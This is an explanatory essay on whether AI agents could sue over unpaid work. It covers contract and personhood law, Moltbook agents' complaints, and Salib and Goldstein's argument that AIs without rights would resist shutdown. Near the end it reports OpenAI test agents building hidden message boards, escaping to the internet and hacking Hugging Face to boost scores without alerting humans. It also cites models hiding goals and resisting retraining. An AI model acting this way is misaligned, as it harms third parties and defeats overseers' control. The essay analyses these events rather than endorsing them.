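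The $100 doesn't look like a wage calculation. According to The Express Tribune, the agent in the viral post complained of debugging around the clock without a "molt day" off. A human employee who worked all 168 hours of a week at the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour would earn $290 for the first 40 hours and, at time and a half, $1,392 for the other 128, a total of $1,682. At the regular rate, $100 would cover less than 14 hours. If the North Carolina complaint repeated the viral post's story, whoever wrote it probably picked a round number.

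### Contract and the value of the work

A freelancer can claim payment without being an employee, and so could an agent if it met the other requirements. The table lists the usual elements of such claims, along with the two other grounds in PolymarketHistory's post.

| Claim | What a human plaintiff would have to prove | Main problem for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The two sides had a valid contract, and the defendant broke it | It can't be a party to a contract |
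| Value of services | The plaintiff provided services that the defendant knowingly accepted, and they weren't a gift | The services legally come from someone else |
| Emotional distress | The defendant's outrageous conduct was meant to cause severe distress and did | Nobody can show that it suffered any |
| Hostile work environment | An employee faced severe or pervasive harassment because of a trait such as race, religion or sex | It isn't an employee |

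A contract requires an agreement between at least two legal persons, each of whom gives or promises something in exchange. An operator who types "fix this bug" hasn't promised to pay for the fix. Even if he did promise his agent $100, as some users promise chatbots a tip in the hope of better answers, the agent isn't a legal person and couldn't enforce the promise. It would also have nothing of its own to offer in exchange, since the operator is already entitled to run the software and use its output.

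Programs help make contracts all the time. North Carolina and nearly every other state have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no human reviews the terms. When an airline's website sells a ticket, the contract is between the airline and the passenger, and the website isn't a party. Similarly, if an OpenClaw agent agreed to clean up a stranger's spreadsheet for $100, the contract would be between the stranger and the operator. A court might hesitate to enforce a bargain that the operator never imagined his agent would make. In that case there would probably be no contract, and the agent still wouldn't be a party to one.

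The claim for the value of services, which lawyers call quantum meruit, looks stronger because it doesn't require a promise. Courts allow it when someone has accepted useful work and it would be unfair to keep the benefit without paying. A homeowner who watches a roofer repair his roof by mistake, and says nothing, may have to pay for the work. An operator likewise knows that his agent is working and keeps the results.

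But the operator has usually paid for the work already, so it is hard to see what he has kept unfairly. OpenClaw is free, but a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI charges him for the model, and he supplies the computer and the electricity. A magistrate could estimate the reasonable value of an agent's debugging from what the model's provider charges for it, and the operator could show receipts for those charges.

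If a stranger accepted the agent's work and never paid, the claim would be much stronger, but it would belong to the operator, not the agent. Similarly, someone who uses a neighbor's tractor may owe the neighbor for it. Unlike a tractor, the agent may have found the job and decided how to do it, but no existing rule on payment for services depends on that difference.

Whether or not an agent can be wronged, the other two grounds, emotional distress and a hostile workplace, would probably fail even for a human on the facts in the viral post. North Carolina courts expect severe distress to be a condition that a professional could diagnose, and calling someone's code "verbose" is ordinary criticism. Federal law on hostile workplaces covers only employers with at least 15 employees, so it wouldn't apply to an operator with one agent and no staff. It also normally requires the worker to complain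 to a federal agency before suing, and the mistreatment must be tied to a trait such as race, religion or sex, which a complaint about long hours doesn't allege.

### Who would get the $100?

Suppose a magistrate mistakenly ordered the defendant to pay the agent $100. Banks verify their customers' identities, so the agent couldn't have opened an account itself. The money would go to an account in the operator's name. He could spend it on a better model or on himself, and the agent couldn't sue him for keeping it.

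Cryptocurrency makes the situation less obvious, because software can create a wallet without a bank. According to *OpenClaw, Moltbook, and How AI Agents Are Becoming Employers in 2026*, by the cryptocurrency company Bitfinity Network, one agent announced on Moltbook that it had set up its own Bitcoin wallet, that its human could not access the keys, and that it had received 50,000 sats. The keys are secret numbers that authorize payments from the wallet. A sat is one hundred-millionth of a bitcoin, so 50,000 would be worth $50 if a bitcoin cost $100,000. Bitfinity calls the agent's independence an illusion, because the operator could still shut the agent down. He could probably also have read the keys if they were in a file on his own computer.

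Even if he couldn't, control isn't the same as ownership. A thief who copies a key can spend the coins without owning them, and a person who forgets his password still owns his. Only a legal person can own property, so the agent's earnings must belong to someone else. No American court seems to have ruled on such a wallet, but the money would most naturally belong to the operator, who runs the software and would own whatever else it produced for him, much as a vending machine's owner owns the coins inside it. If the agent did the work for the operator's company, the company would own the money.

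Ownership is harder to settle if an admirer sent the 50,000 sats as a gift to the agent and didn't mean the operator to have them. A judge could treat the gift as one to the operator, or decide that it had failed and the admirer still owned the money. The agent wouldn't own it in either case. That is now an inference, but Ohio's pending bill would expressly bar AI from owning property.

The same distinction matters when an agent pays a person. RentAHuman.ai, which the software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched in February 2026, lets agents offer people money for physical errands. According to Bitfinity Network, Liteplo became the first worker on his own site when an agent hired him to preach Crustafarianism. An unpaid worker would easily qualify as a plaintiff. But a judgment against the agent would be as useless as one in its favor, so the worker would have to find the human or company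 behind the wallet.

### Where did the complaints come from?

The complaints on Moltbook sounded like office workers' complaints because their language came from offices. IBTimes UK's *Your AI Assistant Hates You* quotes a January 30 post by an agent called bicep, whose human had asked it to summarize a 47-page PDF. The agent described the headers, key insights and action items it had produced, and then the human's reply, "Can you make it shorter." An office worker could have written all of the post except the ending, in which the agent announces that it is deleting its memory files.

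Language models first learn by predicting enormous amounts of mostly human text, and they seem to pick up emotional material at this stage. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) tested this with probes, simple classifiers that try to detect emotion from a model's internal activity. The probes worked as well on models trained only to predict text as on models trained further as assistants. This fits the theory that a model first learns a wide range of human-like characters, and that later training selects a helpful assistant from them. The probes don't show that a model feels anything, but they do suggest that it can convincingly play a burned-out employee without anyone having trained it to resent work.

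*Does overwork make agents Marxist?* describes an experiment meant to bring this character out. In 3,680 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro played "Worker C", one of four workers summarizing technical documents. In half the sessions, a manager accepted the work quickly. In the rest, the manager rejected adequate work five or six times and explained only that it "still isn't fully meeting the rubric". The models then answered a political survey and wrote tweets and op-eds.

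After the repetitive work, the models expressed more doubt about the legitimacy of the system they worked in. The shifts were small, about 2% to 5% on a seven-point scale, and only Claude became noticeably more supportive of labor unions. In the tweets and op-eds, "unionize" and "hierarchy" were the words most typical of the models that had done the repetitive work. The researchers also varied the pay, how polite the manager was, and the threat of being replaced. Unequal pay made no big difference, even when a coin flip decided it. This is some evidence against the idea that agents complain about unpaid labor because they want to be paid, although the pay was only a number in a prompt.

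The researchers explain the shifts as role-play, in which tedious work and an arbitrary boss make the model's output more like the writing of people in that position. In a smaller follow-up, models wrote notes for later sessions, and the change of attitude carried over to new sessions with easy work. OpenClaw agents keep notes too, so a long day of debugging could have influenced the viral post, if the debugging ever happened. But the experiment is weak evidence for this, because its survey included direct questions about unions, and some of the models showed signs of detecting that they were in a study.

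On Moltbook, operators could also ask for such a character directly. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes agents there as closer to "a programmable persona than an independent actor", because people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, manner and topics. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 operators in July and August for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*. All had given their agents guidance or source material, some much more than others. The operators were volunteers whose agents had lasted for weeks, so they may not resemble the people who came for a joke in the first few days.

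Moltbook encouraged agents to write about their humans, so an agent that wrote about its work for a human was following the site's suggestions. Li found the "my human" way of talking in 17.2% of posts before the shutdown in early February and 4.4% afterward, and attributes the fall to an interruption in Moltbook's automatic suggestions. Other accounts gave posts that followed the suggestions an average of about 38 upvotes, against fewer than 8 for the rest.

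A person need not have typed the complaints. In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) studied three Moltbook agents and argues that their precise timing rules out human control. They still borrowed freely from human culture. Islamic scholars judge a saying of the Prophet partly by the chain of people who passed it on, and agents on the site used the same idea to check whether a downloaded skill was safe. An agent could have borrowed a complaint about overtime in the same way.

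Hostility toward humans was also much rarer on Moltbook than the screenshots suggested. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found 21 pro-human expressions for every anti-human one over nine days. *How Agents Represent Humans* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) classified 5,248 judgments that agents made about humans as a group. Of these, 68.5% were about competence, and more than three-quarters of those were negative, typically describing humans as slow or unreliable. Only 9.2% of the judgments were about morality, which would probably include accusations of exploitation. However, the study looked for general claims about humanity, so it would have missed most agents' complaints about a particular human, such as not being paid for overtime.

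## Should AI agents be able to sue?

The case for letting agents like those on Moltbook sue is weak. Their operators can already sue over unpaid work, and nobody has shown that the agents can be hurt. The best arguments for a right to sue concern more capable AIs, which might have interests worth protecting or might be less dangerous if they could settle disputes in court. The main objection is that people would use an AI's legal personhood to escape their own debts.

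### Solum's two test cases

The law professor Lawrence Solum (1992) used two imaginary cases to consider whether an AI could be a legal person in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, an essay in the North Carolina Law Review. He thought the debate about whether machines can think had become too abstract, and that a legal case would force people to say what practical difference the answer made.

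In one case, an AI becomes a trustee, someone who holds property for another person's benefit. The software first helps a human trustee buy shares and pay the beneficiaries. It does this so well that people who set up trusts tell the human to follow its advice, and eventually someone sets up a trust without a human trustee. A trustee legally owns the trust's property and may have to go to court over it, so the software would need at least a limited kind of legal personhood.

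One objection is that a program can't answer for its mistakes. If a trustee invests carelessly, the beneficiaries can sue for the loss, but software has no money of its own. Solum suggests that it could buy insurance, perhaps for less than a human pays. Insurance may not cover deliberate wrongdoing, and a court can't jail a program. Solum replies that his imagined trustee couldn't steal, but he concedes in a footnote that a sufficiently intelligent AI might commit a crime on its own initiative. That concession looks more important than his reply after what OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026.

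The other objection is that an AI may lack the judgment a trustee needs. Solum imagined a trust whose terms call for buying Imperial Russian bonds, and a program that keeps buying them at low prices after the revolution. A trustee also has to be fair to both a beneficiary who needs income now and another who will inherit what is left. If somebody sues the trust, the trustee must decide whether to settle and notice when its own lawyers are running up the bill. Solum found no separate legal category of trustee for easy trusts, so an AI would need enough judgment for the hard ones. He was open to creating such a category, but not for an AI that would have to abandon the trust whenever someone sued.

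None of this depends on whether the AI is conscious, only on whether it can do the job. The same standard could apply to a plaintiff, who has to decide which claims are worth bringing. Paying $96 to file a $100 claim isn't good evidence of that judgment, whether the idea came from the AI or a human.

Solum's other case is closer to the threats on Moltbook. An AI's lawyer sues its owner, arguing that the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, bars anyone from owning it. Solum noted in 1992 that it would already be easy to write a program that demanded its emancipation, so the demand alone proves nothing.

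Solum considers the objection that only humans should have constitutional rights. Corporations have some of these rights, but perhaps only on behalf of their shareholders. He thinks that denying rights to an AI with every quality of a person, just because it isn't human, relies on reasoning like that of slave owners. But he admits he has no answer to someone who believes morality covers only humans. He finds it easier to answer the claim that whoever makes an AI should own it, since parents make children but don't own them.

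The hardest objection is that an AI would lack something essential, such as consciousness, feelings or free will. Solum expects courts to rely heavily on experience with AIs. If jurors dealt every day with AIs that seemed conscious, they might believe an AI that testified it was conscious. But he adds that a court would have good reason to reject the claim if scientists came to understand consciousness and found that the program produced only its outward signs.

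This qualification matters a lot for language models, which can play a resentful worker whether or not they feel anything. An agent's complaint about overtime is therefore much weaker evidence than the same complaint from one of Solum's imaginary machines. Solum concluded that the answer would come from people's experience with AIs and from better theories of the mind. People now have plenty of experience with AIs, but scientists still don't agree on a theory.

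### Rights as a way to keep the peace

Peter Salib, who teaches law at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, want to let AIs make contracts, own property and bring tort claims (suits over wrongs such as deliberate damage). In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they argue that this would make humans safer, and they avoid the question of whether AIs are conscious.

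They have in mind AIs that outperform humans at most economically valuable work and can carry out long plans. They also assume such AIs will be partly misaligned, meaning pursuing some goals that people don't want. They exclude the systems of early 2026, because people could still turn those off.

Under current law, a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it. It often has good reason to, because an AI whose goals overlap with the company's by 40% is worth less to it than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. An AI that can plan will foresee this and resist, since it can't achieve its goals after a shutdown. The police and the government would take the company's side, so the AI also has a reason to disable them. Humans can foresee that too, which gives them a reason to strike first.

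Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and AIs. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone, and an attack by humans includes shutting the AIs down. The numbers below only illustrate which outcomes each side prefers. In the column for welfare rights, humans exploit the AIs' work instead of destroying them.

| What the two sides do | No rights | Welfare rights only | Contract, property and tort rights |
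|---|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Only the AIs attack | AIs 5,000, humans 0 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| Only the humans attack | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 1,500, humans 3,500 | AIs 0, humans 5,000 |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | 3,000 each | Over 5,000 each, after enough trades |

If AIs have no rights, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking yields 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it stays peaceful. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both stayed peaceful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AIs with punishment wouldn't help, because an AI that already expects to be deleted can't be made worse off.

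Welfare rights, such as a right against deletion, help a little. Humans would still make the AIs work for them, but the AIs would get 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by rebelling. But this result is fragile. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans can't give the AIs more than 1,000 and still keep the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. The AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise of these rights, since welfare rights burden humans, who could take them back.

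Trade is different because both sides gain. Suppose a seller values some goods at 1 and a buyer values them at 6. At a price of 3, both end up with 3. But a buyer who pays first may never receive the goods, and a seller who delivers first may never receive the money, so without a court they may not trade at all. If each can sue the other, cheating is no longer profitable. When Salib and Goldstein repeat this trade, each side has earned 5,001 after 1,667 rounds, slightly more than it could get from a successful surprise attack.

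Humans and AIs couldn't rely on a peace treaty, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. A court could enforce a smaller agreement, such as a contract to exchange some computing power for a vaccine. The other two rights make such a contract worth having. Without the right to own property, an AI could lose its pay to anyone who took it, and if people may destroy the AI at will, their offers will sound more like threats.

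As the last column of the table shows, trading is the best choice only if the other side also trades. Against an attacker, a side that trades still gets 0 and a side that attacks gets 1,000, so war remains a stable outcome. The rights would turn a game that always ends in war into one that can end in peace if the two sides trust each other. That would be a big improvement, but Salib and Goldstein overstate it when they call cooperation the dominant strategy.

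The figure of 1,667 trades also assumes that a trade in the distant future is worth as much as one today. According to the paper, discounting the future would generally just mean more trades, but if the discount is too steep, no number of trades is enough. If each trade is worth a fraction d of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, both sides would have to value next year's trades at more than about 80% of this year's. More frequent trading would make this condition easier to meet, but an AI that expected to need nothing from humans in a few years would have little reason to wait.

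Salib and Goldstein's argument requires humans to stay useful to AIs. They rely partly on comparative advantage, the reason a surgeon who types quickly still hires a typist. Even an AI that did everything better than people might pay them for some work so it could spend its own time on something more valuable. But unlike the surgeon, an AI with enough computers can copy itself. People might always have something to sell, but it could be worth less to the AI than the land and energy they use.

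The evidence from human conflicts is encouraging but indirect. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But these groups were far more alike in ability than humans and a very capable AI would be.

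The model also treats all humans as one player, which hides a conflict between them. Humanity might gain from trade with free AIs, while the companies that paid to build them would lose their property. Solum notes in a footnote that there may be little incentive to create an AI if nobody can own it. That might reassure people who fear AIs, but it gives the companies a strong reason to oppose the plan.

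### The argument applied to a $100 debt

Suppose an AI agrees to clean up a stranger's spreadsheet for $100. The job costs the AI $40 in computing and is worth $160 to the client. If both do as they agreed, each gains $60. If the client takes the work and doesn't pay, the client gains $160 and the AI loses $40. An AI that expects this will refuse the job, and neither will gain anything.

Whether a right to sue would help an AI agent collect a $100 debt depends on who pays the court fees. Filing a small claim in North Carolina and having the sheriff deliver it costs $126. If the client must repay the fees after losing, refusing to pay turns a $60 gain into a $66 loss, so even a selfish client will pay. If the AI has to bear the fees, it loses $66 by suing and only $40 by giving up, so the client can safely ignore the threat, as it could with a human freelancer owed the same amount.

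For an OpenClaw agent in February, the example fails at an earlier step, because the loss was the operator's and he could already sue. The agent would probably have worked for free if he had told it to. In the experiment on overworked models, unequal pay did not change the models' attitudes much. A right to sue can change an AI's behavior only if the AI wants the money and can refuse to work without it.

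A claim against the operator would need even more legal change. If he promised his agent $100 and it could sue him, he could still delete it before the hearing, or let it win and then empty its account. The law would have to forbid both to make the claim worth anything, and he would then hardly own the software. Salib and Goldstein accept this for the AIs they have in mind, which is why they propose contract, property and tort rights together.

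It also isn't clear who the creditor would be. An OpenClaw agent is a set of files and a connection to a model that many other people use. If the operator copies the files, he may owe the $100 to either copy, or to both. If he switches to another company's model, the debt might not survive. Salib and Goldstein don't settle how to tell one AI from another, though they suggest that identical copies could act as one party. They also leave open whether an AI could sue for emotional distress, one of the grounds in the reported complaint.

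### Personhood as a shield

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing any damage they caused. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued against the idea that year. They agreed that the law could make robots legal persons. Legislators and courts have already done this for rivers in New Zealand and India, and they can give a legal person as many or as few rights as they like. But they objected that the change would leave people who already have rights worse off.

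Critics of legal personhood for AI agents have warned about legal persons that are accountable but have no money, and others that have money but answer to nobody. Suppose an agent sends a stranger's savings to the wrong account. Today, the stranger would seek the money from the operator. If the agent were a separate legal person, the operator could keep the agent's wallet empty and reply that the claim was against the agent.

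Some people saw limited liability as an advantage of giving AI systems a separate legal existence. The Future of Life Institute (2016), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an article suggesting that AI systems might eventually need this status to reach their full potential. Their designers, manufacturers and owners would then have limited liability, much as a corporation's shareholders do.

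The usual reply to Bryson and her co-authors also compares agents with corporations. Companies shield their owners too, and the law allows this because companies are so useful. Courts can sometimes make owners pay if they have used a company as a front, and legislators could require agents to carry insurance, as Solum's trustee would. But a judge can question or punish a company's human directors, while an agent might have none, and its operator could replace it within minutes.

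Another reply is that the law doesn't have to grant every right at once, a point Bryson and her co-authors make themselves. A statute could let agents sue and still hold operators liable for all the harm their agents do. This would remove most of the liability shield, but not when the agent was the plaintiff. Courts sometimes order a person who brings a baseless suit to pay the other side's costs. If the plaintiff were a penniless agent, the defendant would recover nothing, and the human behind the suit would risk nothing. Agents were easy to register on Moltbook in bulk, so a determined operator could keep supplying new plaintiffs.

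Salib and Goldstein would answer that rights have to come before duties. If an AI has property, a court can take it away, so a fine might influence the AI's behavior. That could be true of an AI that cares about its property, but a fine would not stop an operator who had deliberately set up a penniless agent.

### Can an AI be wronged?

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant thought the moral reasons for AI personhood were too weak to outweigh these costs. Anthropic has since taken the possibility of mistreatment somewhat more seriously. On October 8, 2026, it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, effective November 12. According to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models* (2026), the ban applies only in extreme cases, and not to ordinary frustration, dark creative themes or research. Anthropic has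 said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning that their treatment matters for their own sake.

Anthropic's ban would have done little to protect the agent in the viral post, since calling its code "verbose" is ordinary frustration. The ban also gives the model no claim against anyone. Anthropic made the rule for its customers and decides whether to enforce it.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. If he is right, they have no welfare to protect. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026) reports that he also called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", because he thinks models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. Losing control of models would be a serious problem even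 if he were wrong about consciousness.

Suleyman may well be right that present AIs feel nothing, but nobody can prove it. Some theories explain consciousness by the way information flows through a mind, others by quantum effects in the brain or by the mind's relation to a body, and they have different implications for whether software can be conscious. This uncertainty is a reason for companies to be careful, but it doesn't help an agent in court, because a plaintiff has to prove an injury.

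On control, Salib and Goldstein predict almost the opposite, that AIs without protection will have the most reason to resist. The disagreement is largely about what training can achieve. If developers could reliably build AIs that never learned to care about their own survival, those AIs wouldn't need a bargain to keep them peaceful, and Suleyman's approach would be safer. Salib and Goldstein assume that developers can't, citing experiments in which models hid their goals from testers or resisted attempts to change them.

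They also advise people who worry about AI suffering to ask for contract rights for AIs instead of protection from cruelty. Judges wouldn't have to decide what consciousness is, and humans would benefit from the contracts too. Factory farming suggests how little people will give up to spare others pain. An AI with contract rights could also decide for itself what is good for it. This advice makes sense for an AI with stable goals of its own, but many of an OpenClaw agent's goals come from a text file that its operator can rewrite at any time.

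### Making companies answer for their agents

California has dealt with harm by AIs without making them legal persons. Since January 1, 2026, section 1714.46 of its Civil Code has applied to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. As Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains, these defendants can't argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

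Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, relied on this section when it sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29. The suit concerns Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, which OpenAI's agents hacked in July. According to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Constantin, 2026), it appears to be the first public case that tries to hold a developer liable for harm caused by its rogue AI systems.

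The complaint draws largely on a report by OpenAI and another by METR, a research nonprofit. OpenAI was testing an internal model's hacking skills with its usual cyber safeguards switched off. About 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden message board they had built from an internal software tool. By May 26, they had used a flaw in the tool to reach the internet. OpenAI took the tool offline on July 5 and resumed the tests two days later. The agents soon built another message board.

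About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, looking for data that would improve their test scores. Some called the conduct "out of scope and unethical" in their written reasoning, but they didn't try to alert a human. The breach makes it harder to say, as Salib and Goldstein do, that humans can reliably control present AIs, because OpenAI had to notice what its agents were doing before it could switch them off.

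LASST accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer crime law. It wants a court order barring the company from accessing other people's computers without authorization, directly or through its agents, and it doesn't ask for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

The suit has two weak points. The agents attacked Hugging Face, which wasn't taking action, so LASST has to show an injury of its own. It says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the breach, but OpenAI could argue that section 1714.46 doesn't cover this kind of harm. The computer crime law also requires the defendant to have acted "knowingly". Section 1714.46 stops OpenAI from blaming its agents, but it doesn't clearly allow a court to attribute the agents' knowledge to OpenAI.

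California also sued OpenAI over the breach in November, as Myrow (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. A state enforcing its own laws usually doesn't have to show that it lost staff time, so California's suit may avoid the first of these problems.

If personhood is meant to ensure that someone pays for the damage, California's approach works better than the European Parliament's electronic persons would have. OpenAI has money, and a judge can punish the company for disobeying an order. The section also covers people who merely use an AI, so a Moltbook operator sued in California couldn't defend himself by saying that his agent had acted while he slept.

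Holding the operator liable works less well if the victim can't find the operator or the operator can't pay. Legal personhood for the agent would help only if the agent had money or insurance. Legislators could address both problems more directly by requiring operators to register and insure their agents.

Under California's rule, an AI cannot bring its own claim. This hardly matters for an unpaid bill, because the operator or his company can sue. It would matter much more if AIs turned out to have interests, because the people best placed to sue on behalf of a mistreated AI would often be the ones who had mistreated it.

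The rule could also worsen the conflict that Salib and Goldstein fear. A company that must pay for its AI's conduct has more reason to shut down or retrain an AI it doesn't trust. For the agents of 2026, that is a good result, and OpenAI should probably have done so sooner. But a more capable AI might foresee the shutdown and resist, and its owner's liability would give the AI no reason to cooperate.
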